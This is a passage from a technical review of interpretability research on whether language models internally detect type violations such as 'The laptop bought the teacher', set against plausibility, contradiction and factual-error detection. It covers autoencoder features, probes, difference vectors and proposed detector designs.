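Here z is the feature's activity at a token. If a feature is inactive throughout a good sentence of six tokens and has an activity of 3 at one token of the bad sentence, that pair contributes 3/6 = 0.5 to the average. Features with high scores are candidates for violation detectors.

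Hardy and Padó then set the highest-scoring features to zero and measured how the log-likelihood of each sentence changed. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of random features. They required a real set of detectors to pass three tests:

- **Effect:** removing the features makes the bad sentences more likely, and does so more than removing random ones.
- **Stability:** the log-likelihood of the good sentences changes by less than 0.05 on average.
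- **Preference:** after the removal, the bad sentences are more likely than the good ones, by a larger margin than in the control.

BLiMP's pairs fall into 13 phenomena in this study. One, s-selection (a linguist's term for selectional restrictions), covers the animacy pairs. The table shows how many phenomena passed each test in at least one layer, counting only statistically significant results.

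| Model | Effect | Stability | Preference | All three in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 9 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 13 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 13 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The features usually affected the bad sentences, but they usually affected the good ones too. Only one phenomenon in one model passed all three tests, and no feature worked for every phenomenon.

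The s-selection results for GPT-2 show what typically went wrong. At layer 10, Hardy and Padó removed the 15 features with the highest scores.

| Average log-likelihood | Highest-scoring features removed | Random features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Change for bad sentences | +0.43 | +0.00 |
| Change for good sentences | +0.22 | +0.01 |
| Bad minus good after the removal | +0.98 | +0.76 |

An increase of 0.43 makes a bad sentence about 53% more likely, so the features passed the test for effect. But the good sentences also became about 24% more likely, and this change of 0.22 is more than four times the limit for stability. Because the features also lower the likelihood of ordinary sentences, they aren't dedicated to violations.

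The features passed the preference test, but the last row makes this less impressive. Removing them widened the difference between bad and good sentences by 0.43 − 0.22 = 0.21, to 0.98. The difference was therefore about 0.77 beforehand, which means the bad sentences were already about twice as likely as the good ones on average. GPT-2 can still prefer the good sentence in most pairs, because a few large differences can outweigh many small ones in the average. For instance, a common noun such as "eye" may be far more probable at the start of a sentence than a particular person's name. The useful figure is the increase of 0.21, compared with about −0.01 for random features.

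Even that figure partly reflects how Hardy and Padó chose the features. They picked those that were more active in bad sentences, so setting them to zero changes the hidden states of bad sentences more. We should therefore expect some difference in the size of the effect, though the likelihood doesn't have to go up.

### Why the search may have failed

Hardy and Padó suggest three explanations for their negative result. The sensitivity score may have selected the wrong features, the autoencoders may not have recovered the right ones, or the signal may be spread across several layers.

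Some features that score as sensitive to type violations may only be tracking the nouns in the bad sentences. In BLiMP's animacy pairs, a feature for pictures or body parts is more active in the bad sentences, so it would get a high sensitivity score even if it had nothing to do with violations. Removing it would also affect sentences in which a picture or an eye is acceptable. Scoring features on pairs that include acceptable sentences such as "Amanda was impressed by some picture" would filter out many of these false candidates.

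The test also has a timing problem that better scores wouldn't fix. In "Amanda was respected by some picture", a violation detector can't become active before "picture", but GPT-2 has already calculated the probability of "picture" at "some". Removing the detector could therefore change only the probability of the full stop. In "The eye visited Irene", the mismatch appears at "visited", and only "Irene" and the full stop remain. Even a perfect detector might therefore affect the sentence's likelihood too little to pass the test. A feature that is active at "some" could have a larger effect, but it is equally active in the good sentence, which has the same words up to that point. The test is better suited to features that shape the model's expectations than to features that register a violation.

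The second explanation depends on how well sparse autoencoders work. An autoencoder may split a general feature into narrower ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of punctuation, which can be split into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, with none for punctuation in general. In the related problem of absorption, the general feature remains but is inactive in cases that a narrower feature covers. Splitting could similarly replace a general feature for type violations with one feature for objects that act and another for abstract things that people eat.

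Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, though they explained about 71% of the variance. On real models, autoencoders with partly random features did about as well as fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. If autoencoders miss this much, failing to find a violation feature is weak evidence that a model has no violation signal.

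Absorption alone probably doesn't explain the result. The Gemma autoencoders are designed to keep general features from disappearing into specific ones, yet almost no phenomenon passed the stability test in the two smaller Gemma models. Hardy and Padó also tried removing only the highest-scoring feature, but the good sentences still usually changed too much. Part of the difficulty may be that the limit of 0.05 is strict. For one phenomenon in GPT-2, even removing random features changed the good sentences by 0.07.

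Studies of grammatical errors give indirect evidence for the third explanation. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained linear probes to tell ordinary sentences from versions with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. On BLiMP, the probes identified the grammatical sentence in 80% to 88% of pairs, compared with 75% to 79% for the models' probabilities. Probes restricted to small random sets of neurons from all layers also worked fairly well, so the information must be present in many places, but about ten well-chosen neurons were enough for good results. A model may therefore hold many copies of the same information, in which case removing features from one layer would leave the copies in other layers intact.

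Such copies would explain a weak effect on bad sentences, but not directly why good sentences changed, which was the more common failure. The probes may also provide little evidence about type violations, because they did worse than the models' probabilities on pairs that differed only in plausibility.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, studied individual units instead of autoencoder features. For each of BLiMP's 67 sets, they found the 1% of a model's units whose activity differed most between good and bad sentences. Setting these units to zero lowered accuracy on other pairs from the same set by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The average effect ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.9 in Gemma 3 4B. Different kinds of agreement shared many units, but no unit was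 in the top 1% for all 67 sets, which fits Hardy and Padó's failure to find a universal feature. This test is less strict than theirs, since it requires only that a model gets worse at choosing between two sentences, not that the good sentences keep their likelihood.

### Separate from grammatical errors

If a model has no single detector for all errors, type violations may register differently from grammatical errors, as results from RoBERTa's layers suggest. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, tested for a single detector in 25 models. They computed difference vectors between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in the last layer, then classified new sentences by which side of the boundary they fell on. A vector from one kind of error often worked for others, especially in larger models. It worked at the first word where the error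 became certain and at the end of the sentence, but not at the word just before the error.

One of their collections, SCaMP, comes in two versions. The plausible version contains ordinary grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In the implausible version, every sentence, grammatical or not, breaks a selectional restriction. Vectors from the plausible version lost only about 1 percentage point of accuracy on the implausible one, so grammatical errors remain readable when a type violation is also present. This suggests that the vectors don't measure oddness in general, because they would then have had trouble with a version in which every sentence is odd.

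This doesn't quite show that type violations have no effect along the same direction. Before fitting or testing the vectors, Li and Kim subtracted an average from the hidden states. If they calculated it separately for each version, this step would also have removed any constant shift that the type violations produced. It would be more direct to compare grammatical sentences with and without a violation. Li and Kim did something close to this with sets of sentences that differed in plausibility, truth and other properties, including some pairs from Hu, Sosa and Ullman's study of impossible events. Vectors for grammaticality worked on only 11% of these, compared with 56% of the grammatical sets. (Other researchers have fitted difference vectors to the kinds of impossibility themselves, which the next section covers.)

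The boundary also depends on how researchers label the sentences. In Li and Kim's data, "Amanda was respected by some picture" is labeled ungrammatical because it comes from BLiMP, while a SCaMP sentence that breaks a selectional restriction can be labeled grammatical. Chomsky left open whether such sentences are ungrammatical. A vector fitted to BLiMP's animacy pairs will classify type violations as grammatical errors because the pairs are labeled that way, so the choice of training sentences can determine whether the model appears to represent a type violation as a grammatical error.

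## Telling a type violation from an unlikely, impossible or contradictory statement

A program that catches type violations shouldn't flag every odd sentence. "The boy tutored the nanny" is unusual, but both participants are people, as "tutored" requires. "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer" describes something physically impossible, but a freezer is the kind of thing that can contain a cake. If a signal in the model is as strong for these sentences as for "The laptop bought the teacher", it measures oddness in general. Some researchers call the laptop sentence impossible and others call it inconceivable, but it is a type violation under either name.

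### What probabilities can separate

*Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) compared the probabilities that five models, from BERT to the 30-billion-parameter MPT, assigned to plausible and implausible sentences. People rated the same sentences for plausibility. The table shows how often the plausible sentence in a pair got the higher score.

| Example | Problem with the second sentence | Models, average | People |
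|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher bought the laptop / The laptop bought the teacher | type violation | 96% | 100% |
| The actor won the award / The actor won the battle | unlikely | 89% | 99% |
| The cop is arresting the criminal / The criminal is arresting the cop | unlikely | 85% | 100% |
| The nanny tutored the boy / The boy tutored the nanny | unlikely | 78% | 95% |

The models did best on type violations. The pairs about the actor also combine a person with a thing, so the difference in category doesn't fully explain the advantage. Kauf and colleagues suggest that it comes partly from what people write about. People seldom write about laptops buying teachers, but they do write about unlikely events, often because those events are unlikely. Simple statistics also provide much of the information needed for the laptop pairs. An older method combining fixed word vectors with counts of which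 nouns occur with which verbs got 90% of them right, but it was at chance on the pairs about people.

These figures all come from comparing two sentences, but a detector has to judge one sentence by itself, and probabilities are much less useful for that. When Kauf and colleagues rescaled all scores to run from 0 to 1, people's ratings for the teacher sentences and the laptop sentences differed by 0.78 on average, while the models' scores differed by only 0.19 and overlapped heavily. The main reason is that a sentence's probability depends mostly on which words it contains. A sensible sentence with rare words, such as "The milliner adorned the fedora", can easily be less probable than a type violation with common ones. Replacing words with near-synonyms, as in "The instructor purchased the computer", also changed the models' scores much more than it changed people's ratings.

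In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman compared surprisal across their four kinds of ending, from "ice" to "yesterday". On average, it rose from probable to improbable to impossible endings and was highest for type violations. They estimated that phrases of all four kinds are about equally frequent in real text, so phrase frequency alone can't explain this order.

But the order can reverse when a word of the wrong kind fits the topic. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* with five endings for sentences such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the". "Doctor" is a typical ending, "patient" and "guest" are possible but less typical, and "medication" and "stamp" are impossible because neither can discover anything. "Doctor", "patient" and "medication" are related to the topic, while "guest" and "stamp" aren't. The table shows the percentage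 of 154 pairs in which each model assigned the possible ending a higher probability.

| Possible ending / type violation | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | BLOOM 560M |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor / stamp | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| doctor / medication | 98 | 94 | 89 |
| patient / medication | 79 | 73 | 78 |
| guest / stamp | 79 | 75 | 85 |
| guest / medication | 31 | 17 | 41 |

In the last row, the models usually preferred the type violation. Michaelov and colleagues tested dozens of models, and none got more than 43% of these pairs right. In Mandarin, where the pairs differed in the verb, no model got more than half right. The models tended to prefer "The student baffled the math problem" to "The student hung the math problem".

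Michaelov and colleagues tested ten Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, throughout their training. The models improved on the other comparisons, but none rose above chance at any point in training on the one between guests and medication. Word frequency also affected the results, so relatedness may not account for the whole effect.

This is a serious problem for a detector based on probability, but it doesn't show that the models lack information about the mismatch. A text about a cure is much more likely to mention medication than a guest, so training a model to predict words would tend to raise the probability it assigns to "medication". After the model processes the word, its hidden states could still encode that medication is the wrong kind of thing.

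### Probes for impossible and unlikely events

Kauf and colleagues looked for such information by training linear probes to classify single sentences as plausible or implausible. In the later layers, probes trained on sentences like the one about the laptop were almost perfectly accurate on other sentences of that kind. They did worse on sentences like "The boy tutored the nanny". Kauf and colleagues conclude that violations of selectional restrictions have a distinct signature in the hidden states.

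The reverse test complicates this conclusion. Probes trained on the nanny sentences did about as well on the laptop sentences as on new nanny sentences. If the two kinds of implausibility had nothing in common inside the model, these probes would have performed at chance on the laptop sentences. The hidden states therefore seem to contain some information about implausibility in general, and some that helps only with the laptop sentences.

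That second part may have little to do with the verb. In the active voice, the bad sentences in the laptop set begin with a thing and the good ones with a person. A probe could learn this difference, but it would not help the probe tell nannies from boys. It would also mislead the probe in the passive voice, where the sensible sentence "The laptop was bought by the teacher" begins with a thing. When Kauf and colleagues trained probes on active sentences and tested them on passive ones, or the reverse, accuracy did fall below chance in the early layers.

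Probes trained on both active and passive sentences were as accurate as those trained and tested on only one voice, so the hidden states must also contain information that doesn't depend on word order. As with BLiMP's animacy pairs, though, that information could be about whether the agent is inanimate rather than whether it suits the verb.

### Difference vectors between kinds of event

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for directions that separate probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events. By "inconceivable" they mean a violation of a selectional restriction, as in "Someone baked a cake inside a sigh". They call these directions modal difference vectors, because "modal" refers to what is possible or necessary. They computed one for each pair of categories, using the sentences from *Shades of Zero*:

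1. They ran the model separately on two sentences that differ only in category, such as a probable one and an inconceivable one, and stored the hidden state at each sentence's final full stop.
2. They subtracted the second state from the first.
3. They averaged the results over all n pairs, which gives the vector v = (1/n) Σ (r₊ − r₋), where r₊ and r₋ are the two hidden states.
4. To classify a new pair, they took the dot product of v with each sentence's hidden state. The sentence with the higher value goes in the first category.

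They chose the layer for each vector by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the vector on four fifths of the pairs and testing it on the rest.

Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, and two training pairs give the differences (2, −1) and (2, 3). Their average is v = (2, 1). The next table shows v applied to four new sentences.

| Sentence | Hidden state | Dot product with v |
|---|---|---|
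| The teacher bought the laptop | (1, 4) | 6 |
| The laptop bought the teacher | (0, 3) | 3 |
| The milliner adorned the fedora | (1, 0) | 2 |
| The fedora adorned the milliner | (0, −1) | −1 |

The vector classifies both pairs correctly, because the sensible sentence has the higher value each time.

All the type violations in the training sentences put something non-physical, such as a sigh, where something physical belongs. To see whether the vectors had captured anything broader, Lepori and colleagues tested them on three other collections. The first contains biological impossibilities, such as being born with two wings. The second is Michaelov and colleagues' English sentences, including "The scientific research was funded by the microscope", which is compared with a version ending in the possible but unrelated "traveler". The third is Kauf and colleagues' laptop sentences. The last two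 collections contain animacy violations, so the vectors had to transfer from one type constraint to another.

In the five models with at least two billion parameters, the vectors did at least as well as sentence probabilities for every pair of categories in these collections. They were reliably right on the sentence pairs where the probabilities had been misleading, with endings such as "traveler" and "microscope", and on the laptop pairs, where both sentences contain the same words.

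The difference vectors succeed on both collections, so they must contain more than a marker of whether the last noun is a person. In the microscope pairs, the good sentence ends in a person and the bad one in a thing, so such a marker would be enough to get them right. It would get the laptop pairs wrong, because the bad sentence "The laptop bought the teacher" ends in a person. This may be why one baseline, which used the directions along which ordinary text varies most, did well on the microscope pairs but not on the laptop pairs. The difference vectors could still be detecting how little sense a sentence makes, with type violations as an extreme case.

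Telling a type violation from an impossible event would be a better test of this. But none of the three new collections contains both, so Lepori and colleagues could test the vector for this distinction only on held-out sentences from *Shades of Zero*. In those sentences, the impossible events have a physical object where the type violations have something non-physical. The vector could therefore separate them by whether the noun is abstract, even if it doesn't represent any conflict between the noun and the verb.

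### Why larger models do better and type violations separate first

Lepori and colleagues also tested six models with fewer than two billion parameters, and the vectors transferred much less well. Sentence probabilities were more accurate than the vectors at distinguishing probable events from type violations. Lepori and colleagues attribute this to the smaller models having no single direction that reliably covers both concreteness and animacy violations. The small models still distinguished the type violations in *Shades of Zero* from other sentences, so they didn't lack the distinction altogether. They may represent the two kinds of violation in separate directions, or represent only one well.

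Two billion parameters is only a rough dividing line, because the study includes no models between the largest of the six smaller ones, at 1.5 billion, and the two-billion group. The difference could also come partly from the training data, since four of the six smaller models are versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on far less text than the newer models. Comparing models of several sizes trained on the same text would show how much size matters.

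Within *Shades of Zero*, the same distinctions emerged in the same order as model size increased, from earlier to later layers, and over the training of OLMo 2 7B. The vectors first separated type violations from everything else, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible.

Lepori and colleagues suggest that type violations come first because word statistics are enough to detect them. A model can reject "inside a sigh" if it has learned what kinds of noun follow "inside a", and it has seen many examples. To reject baking in a freezer, it has to combine particular facts about freezers and baking. This fits Nava and Wyart's account, in which broad categories explain more of the co-occurrence pattern in text than narrow ones do.

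The early separation might also be easier than it looks, because a direction for abstract nouns would be enough to produce it. It therefore doesn't show that models also detect narrower mismatches early, such as a laptop buying something. It also doesn't conflict with the late traces in RoBERTa and Phi-2, because those studies used coarser measures that could miss a signal along one direction.

### Judging one sentence at a time

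The worked example above also shows why choosing within a pair is easier than judging one sentence. The two sensible sentences have values of 6 and 2, and the two type violations have 3 and −1. The sensible sentence has the higher value in both pairs, but no threshold classifies all four sentences correctly, because any threshold low enough to accept the sentence about the milliner, at 2, also accepts the one in which a laptop buys a teacher, at 3. A vector can therefore be highly accurate on pairs and still misclassify many single sentences.

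Lepori and colleagues came closer to judging single sentences when they used the vectors to predict how people categorise each sentence. They computed the sentence's dot products with three vectors, for the steps from probable to improbable, improbable to impossible, and impossible to inconceivable. A logistic regression used these three numbers to predict what share of people would put the sentence in each category. They tested the regression on each sentence after training it on all the others. The table gives examples from Gemma 2 9B, where each figure is the predicted or actual share of people who call the event possible.

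| Someone is about to... | People | Predicted from vectors | Predicted from probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| clean a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| stay awake for five hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| stay awake for five days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for five years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The predictions from probability hardly distinguished between the events, while those from the vectors followed people's answers closely. The vectors have an advantage because they provide three numbers instead of one, but other sets of three directions, including random ones, predicted people's answers less well than these vectors did. The predictions from the vectors also tended to be more evenly divided when people disagreed about a sentence.

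This is better evidence for a detector than accuracy on pairs, though the sentences are short and all begin the same way. In varied text, length and topic would also affect the hidden state at the full stop, so a threshold learned from these sentences might not work.

The examples also don't isolate type violations, since people chose only between "possible" and "impossible". Cleaning a cloud might violate a restriction that "clean" applies only to things with a surface, or it might just be physically impossible. Staying awake for five years involves no type violation, yet it got the same 0.05 from people.

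Two other sets of human judgements do include type violations. In *Shades of Zero*, people sorted events into all four categories, and in a separate study by Hu, Sosa and Ullman, people judged whether a sentence was "total nonsense". The vectors predicted both sets of judgements better than the baselines did. For the four-category judgements, leaving out any one of the three vectors made the predictions significantly worse. The vector for the step from impossible to inconceivable therefore adds information that the other two don't contain, although that information could still be about abstract nouns.

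### What the key vector may be measuring

Lepori and colleagues examined the three vectors further by applying them to sentences that people had rated. These included 2,000 short, varied sentences rated for how easy they are to picture, how grammatical they are and how much they bring physical objects or places to mind.

The vector from probable to improbable correlated well with how likely people thought an event was. The vector from improbable to impossible correlated with several properties, including grammaticality, which makes it harder to interpret. The vector from impossible to inconceivable correlated mainly with how easy a sentence is to picture and how much it suggests physical objects or places. Lepori and colleagues suggest that people, too, may separate impossible from inconceivable events by trying to imagine them. For example, it's easy to picture someone holding a drink over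 a fire, but not someone chilling one with yesterday.

Because of this correlation, a detector that relied on this vector would probably confuse some abstract sentences with type violations. For example, "The committee postponed its decision" contains no type violation, but it's harder to picture than "The dog chased the ball". The detector might also miss the laptop that buys a teacher, which is easy to picture as a cartoon. A useful test would compare sensible abstract sentences with easily pictured type violations.

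Lepori and colleagues also used steering to test whether the vectors affect the output. They wrote 30 sentence openings and had Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B continue them, adding a difference vector multiplied by five to the models' hidden states. Gemma normally completed "Someone fed the child with a" with phrases such as "spoon" or "bottle of milk". Steering towards impossible events produced "video game" and "snake", and steering towards inconceivable ones produced "smile" and "team".

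They then measured the surprisal of the new words in the unmodified models. Surprisal was lowest without steering and generally rose from the improbable vector to the impossible and inconceivable ones. But the controls did not include random steering vectors, which could also make the output stranger. The inconceivable vector may also simply be longer than the others, and so change the hidden states more.

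The output didn't separate the categories cleanly either. When the researchers steered Gemma towards impossible events, it also wrote that the child was fed with a "new song", which looks more like a type violation. When they steered Llama towards inconceivable events, it completed "Someone hit the ball with a" with "bat" and "club", which are ordinary. The experiment is preliminary evidence that the vectors can affect which words a model produces, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses them to avoid type violations.

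### Contradictions and paradoxes

A statement can be contradictory without violating a type constraint. In "The object is entirely red and not red at the same time", the two claims can't both be true, but an object can have a colour. "This sentence is false" doesn't violate a type constraint either, since a sentence can be false. A detector for type violations shouldn't flag either sentence, even if a detector for nonsense would.

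*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) tested how Gemma 3 4B handles such statements. The study used 17 familiar cases, including square circles and the barber who shaves everyone who doesn't shave himself. Each case had an original statement, three rewordings and a coherent control such as "A square is drawn inside a circle", for a total of 85 prompts. Gemma had to label each statement as coherent, a contradiction, a paradox or underdetermined, meaning it raises a real conceptual question without contradicting itself.

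Gemma chose the expected label for 55% of the prompts. It called 58 of the 85 statements paradoxes, including half of the contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent controls. Its answers therefore only roughly separated problematic statements from coherent ones, and were even less reliable at identifying the kind of problem.

A linear probe on the hidden state just before Gemma's answer did better at separating coherent statements from the rest. Its balanced accuracy peaked at 0.79 in layer 18. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two groups, so guessing gives 0.5. All five versions of each case were in the same data split, so the probe was never tested on a reworded version of a case it had trained on. Classifiers that used only the words, characters or length of the statements scored between 0.49 and 0.54.

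Lee points out that every coherent statement was a control, which is an important weakness. The probe could therefore have picked up a difference in how Lee wrote the controls, although the low scores of the word-based classifiers make an obvious difference in wording unlikely. The prompt also defined the four labels and asked Gemma to choose one, so the hidden state just before the answer may contain a judgement that Gemma makes only when asked. A detector running on ordinary text couldn't rely on that judgement. A second probe, trained to predict whether Gemma would answer "coherent", reached 0.92, but Gemma gave that answer only 12 times.

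Lee also used a sparse autoencoder at layer 12 to look for features that were most active for one of the four labels. One feature was active on only three of the 32 paradoxes (9%) and on none of the other statements. Lee warns that a few surface patterns can make a feature look this selective.

Lee suggests, based on Gemma's wrong answers, that the model represents that something is wrong with a statement more readily than it represents what is wrong. If this also holds for type violations, a type-violation detector might also respond to contradictions, so its test set should include contradictions that contain no type violations.

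## Catching type violations in text a model writes

Researchers wrote most of the test sentences described so far, and in many of the tests half the sentences were wrong on purpose. Errors in a model's own text are different and much rarer, so a signal that separates "The teacher bought the laptop" from "The laptop bought the teacher" may miss them.

### How a model's own errors differ

A model samples each word from its own predictions, so most words it writes had a fairly high probability, though sampling occasionally picks an improbable one. It therefore seldom writes the violations that surprisal would catch most easily. Those it does write should often fit the topic but not the verb, like "medication" in the sentence about discovering a cure. *TGEA* (He, Peng and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a small Chinese model, which wrote that a doctor "removed Liu Li's surgery", where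 "surgery" should have been "tumour".

If a model writes that a surgeon removed a surgery from a patient, the error may leave a weaker trace than one in a sentence where a laptop buys a teacher. Had the model used the information that nobody can remove a surgery from a patient, it would probably have given the word "surgery" a low score. The mismatch could still become readable after the model writes the word, but this has to be tested on errors of this kind.

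*TGEA 2.0* (Ge, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence that errors in generated text are hard to detect from probabilities. It pairs faulty sentences from four Chinese models with human corrections. A separate small GPT-2 model gave the corrected sentence the higher probability in only 55% of pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and people were right 87% of the time. On the laptop pairs, the models Kauf and colleagues tested were right 96% of the time. The comparison is loose because the languages and models differ, and the errors in the Chinese pairs also include missing and repeated words.

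Writers also break type constraints on purpose. "The company swallowed its rival" is a normal sentence, even though "swallow" literally requires an animate subject and an object that can be ingested. Androutsopoulos and Dale concede that selectional restrictions can't account for metaphor. In a story about a peanut in love, nearly every sentence about the peanut breaks a constraint. A detector has to accept these sentences, and it won't learn to do so from training on literal sentences built from templates.

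### Errors that people have labelled in generated text

A brief search found no study that tests whether a model's hidden states can be used to detect type violations in text it generated freely. The nearest work is the TGEA datasets, in which people marked and corrected errors in generated Chinese sentences. The table shows four of these sentences in English translation, the last three from the *TGEA 2.0 Supplementary Materials* (2022).

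| Generated text, shortened | Correction | Is it a type violation? |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor removed Liu Li's surgery | tumour | Yes, an event stands where a physical thing belongs |
| He wrenched himself away from countless whiplash marks | ropes | Probably, since a mark can't hold anyone |
| There is no better lining than rosewood | wood | Yes, but no verb is involved |
| Grape skins are generally ripe apple skins | grape skins | No, it is false but has the right kind of thing |

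The annotators' categories don't separate type violations from other errors. They classed the whiplash marks and the apple skins as "inappropriate combination", and the rosewood as a commonsense error. Inappropriate combinations make up 27% of the errors in the second dataset, but the category also includes wrong function words, so that figure isn't a count of type violations.

The datasets can't show how often current models make such errors either. Ge and colleagues found errors in 36,023 of 195,629 sentences, or 18%, but they chose a mixture of prompts that encouraged errors. Their models had between 110 million and 2.6 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models have.

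Automatic detection worked poorly. Ge and colleagues trained two BERT-style classifiers to identify the faulty sentences. The better one reached an F1 of 30.9% on the test set, compared with 31.1% for flagging every sentence and 74.5% for people. On the first dataset, which had equal numbers of good and faulty texts, the best classifier was right 66.8% of the time and people 93.6%. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to label errors in generated English passages. When it reported a commonsense error, it was right 77% of the time, but it found only 6% of commonsense errors.

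These classifiers used only the finished text, not the hidden states behind it, and they are much worse at understanding text than current models. A hidden-state detector should be compared with a strong current model that proofreads the same text, because that is what it would have to outperform in practice.

### A probe for the violation itself

One possible design trains a linear probe to recognise type violations directly. It would work as follows:

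1. Collect sentences with and without type violations, preferably from the model's own output, and ask people to label them.
2. Run the model on each sentence and store the hidden state at the word that completes the mismatch. In "The laptop bought the teacher", this word is "bought".
3. Train the probe on these states and test it on new verbs and nouns.
4. Choose a threshold that produces few false alarms on ordinary text.
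5. While the model writes, raise an alarm whenever the probe's score passes the threshold.

The program can flag a type violation only after the model has chosen a word, so it would have to delete the word and make the model choose again.

Kauf and colleagues' probes and Lepori and colleagues' modal difference vectors show that something like steps 2 and 3 can work on sentences given to a model. But if such a probe partly detects abstract nouns or general oddness, it will flag many good sentences.

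Step 1 is also difficult. If one sentence in 1,000 contains a violation, people would have to read about a million sentences to collect 1,000 examples. Replacing nouns in good sentences would be an easier way to get examples, but the model wouldn't have generated those nouns itself, so the probe could detect those violations and still miss "surgery".

### Comparing two categories

A second design, a category check, compares the kind of thing an entity is with the kind that its place in the sentence requires:

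1. Find the entity and read its category from the hidden state at the last token of its name.
2. Find the word that restricts the entity and the role the entity plays, such as the buyer in "bought".
3. Determine which categories that role accepts.
4. Add up the probabilities of the accepted categories and raise an alarm if the total is low.

The total can be written as

fit = Σ P(c | h) · A(c)

Here P(c | h) is the probability the probe gives to category c from the hidden state h, and A(c) is 1 if the role allows c and 0 otherwise. Suppose the probe gives "laptop" a 95% chance of being an artefact, 3% an organisation and 2% a person. The buyer can be a person or an organisation, so the fit is 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05 and the program flags the sentence. If the probe gives "Apple" a 70% chance of being an organisation and 30% a food, the fit is 0.70 and the program accepts the sentence.

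The evidence is strongest for reading the category. Popovič and Färber's probes, for example, labelled names accurately when given their boundaries, and ran while the model was writing. But they handled only names, so they would skip "laptop" and "surgery", and their categories were too broad to check a verb such as "drink". There is weaker evidence that a model's hidden states encode who did what, so step 2 might need a separate grammar parser.

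Step 3 could use a dictionary of verbs or the model's own predictions. A dictionary doesn't share the model's mistakes, but it needs an entry for every sense of every verb, including verbs as narrow as the Hebrew one for picking grapes. The model's predictions, used as in Punzo and colleagues' comparison of animate and inanimate nouns, cover every verb. But a model that is about to write "surgery" has already given that word a high score, so its predictions may wrongly suggest that the verb takes events as well as physical things.

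Mistakes in each step also add up. The program might have to find the entity, label it, identify its role and look up the constraint. If each step were independently right 95% of the time, all four would be right only 81% of the time. A sentence with several entities needs several such checks. Propositional probes combine some of these steps, but they infer the relation from the category, so a category check would have to take the relation from the verb.

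However, a category check can show why it flagged some text, for example because an artefact fills the buyer's role, while a violation probe gives only a score. The next table shows the expected behaviour of each design in some difficult cases.

| Text | Violation probe | Category check |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor removed Liu Li's surgery | May miss it, because the model found the word likely | Catches it if the probe separates events from physical things |
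| The capital of the United States is Shanghai | Passes it, unless it responds to errors in general | Passes it, because Shanghai is a city |
| The company swallowed its rival | False alarm, unless the training text included metaphors | False alarm, unless the dictionary lists this sense of "swallow" |
| The peanut was elated (in a story about a living peanut) | May pass it, if the hidden state reflects the story | False alarm, unless the decoded category has changed |

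### Detectors of factual error

Researchers have done much more work on detecting factual errors, often called hallucinations, from a model's hidden states than on detecting type violations. The research on factual errors is the closest evidence that a probe can find mistakes in a model's own output.

*HARP* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2025) applies singular value decomposition to the model's unembedding vectors to rank directions in the hidden state by how strongly they affect the scores of possible next tokens. It keeps only the weakest 5% or so, which hardly influence the choice of token. A small neural network turns the hidden state's components along these directions into an error score for each token, and the highest token score becomes the score for the whole answer.

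On TriviaQA questions with Llama 3.1 8B, HARP's AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.76 for the best other method. On another set of questions, HARP's AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.70 when Hu and colleagues used the hidden state without selecting the weak directions. They call these directions the "reasoning subspace", but the results show only that the directions help predict errors, which they could do without containing reasoning.

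In the HARP paper's example, an answer names Shanghai as the capital of the United States. HARP gave the token "Shanghai" a score of 0.73, while every token in the correct answer scored below 0.01. The answer is false, but a category check would pass it because Shanghai is a city. HARP's score also doesn't show whether the model named the wrong city or something that isn't a city.

Part of HARP's success may come from recognising unfamiliar questions. The researchers trained it on questions that the model answered correctly at least once in ten attempts. The test also included questions the model never answered correctly, where any sign that a question was unfamiliar would help.

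Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found sparse autoencoder features in two Gemma 2 models that were active on known entities and inactive on unknown ones, or the reverse. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. One feature was active on unknown entities of all four kinds they tested (basketball players, films, cities and songs). It responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", for example. Another was active on known entities of all four kinds.

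The chat version of Gemma 2 2B appears to use this information. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model refuse to answer nearly all of 100 questions. The added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state, which is a very large change, but random features at the same strength served as a control. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer, which is better evidence that the model normally relies on it.

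Ferrando and colleagues' features indicate whether the model recognises an entity, regardless of its category. A detector based on them would have no basis for flagging "The laptop bought the teacher", because both nouns are familiar. It might, however, flag a sentence about an obscure village even if the sentence violated no type constraint.

#### Errors in long answers

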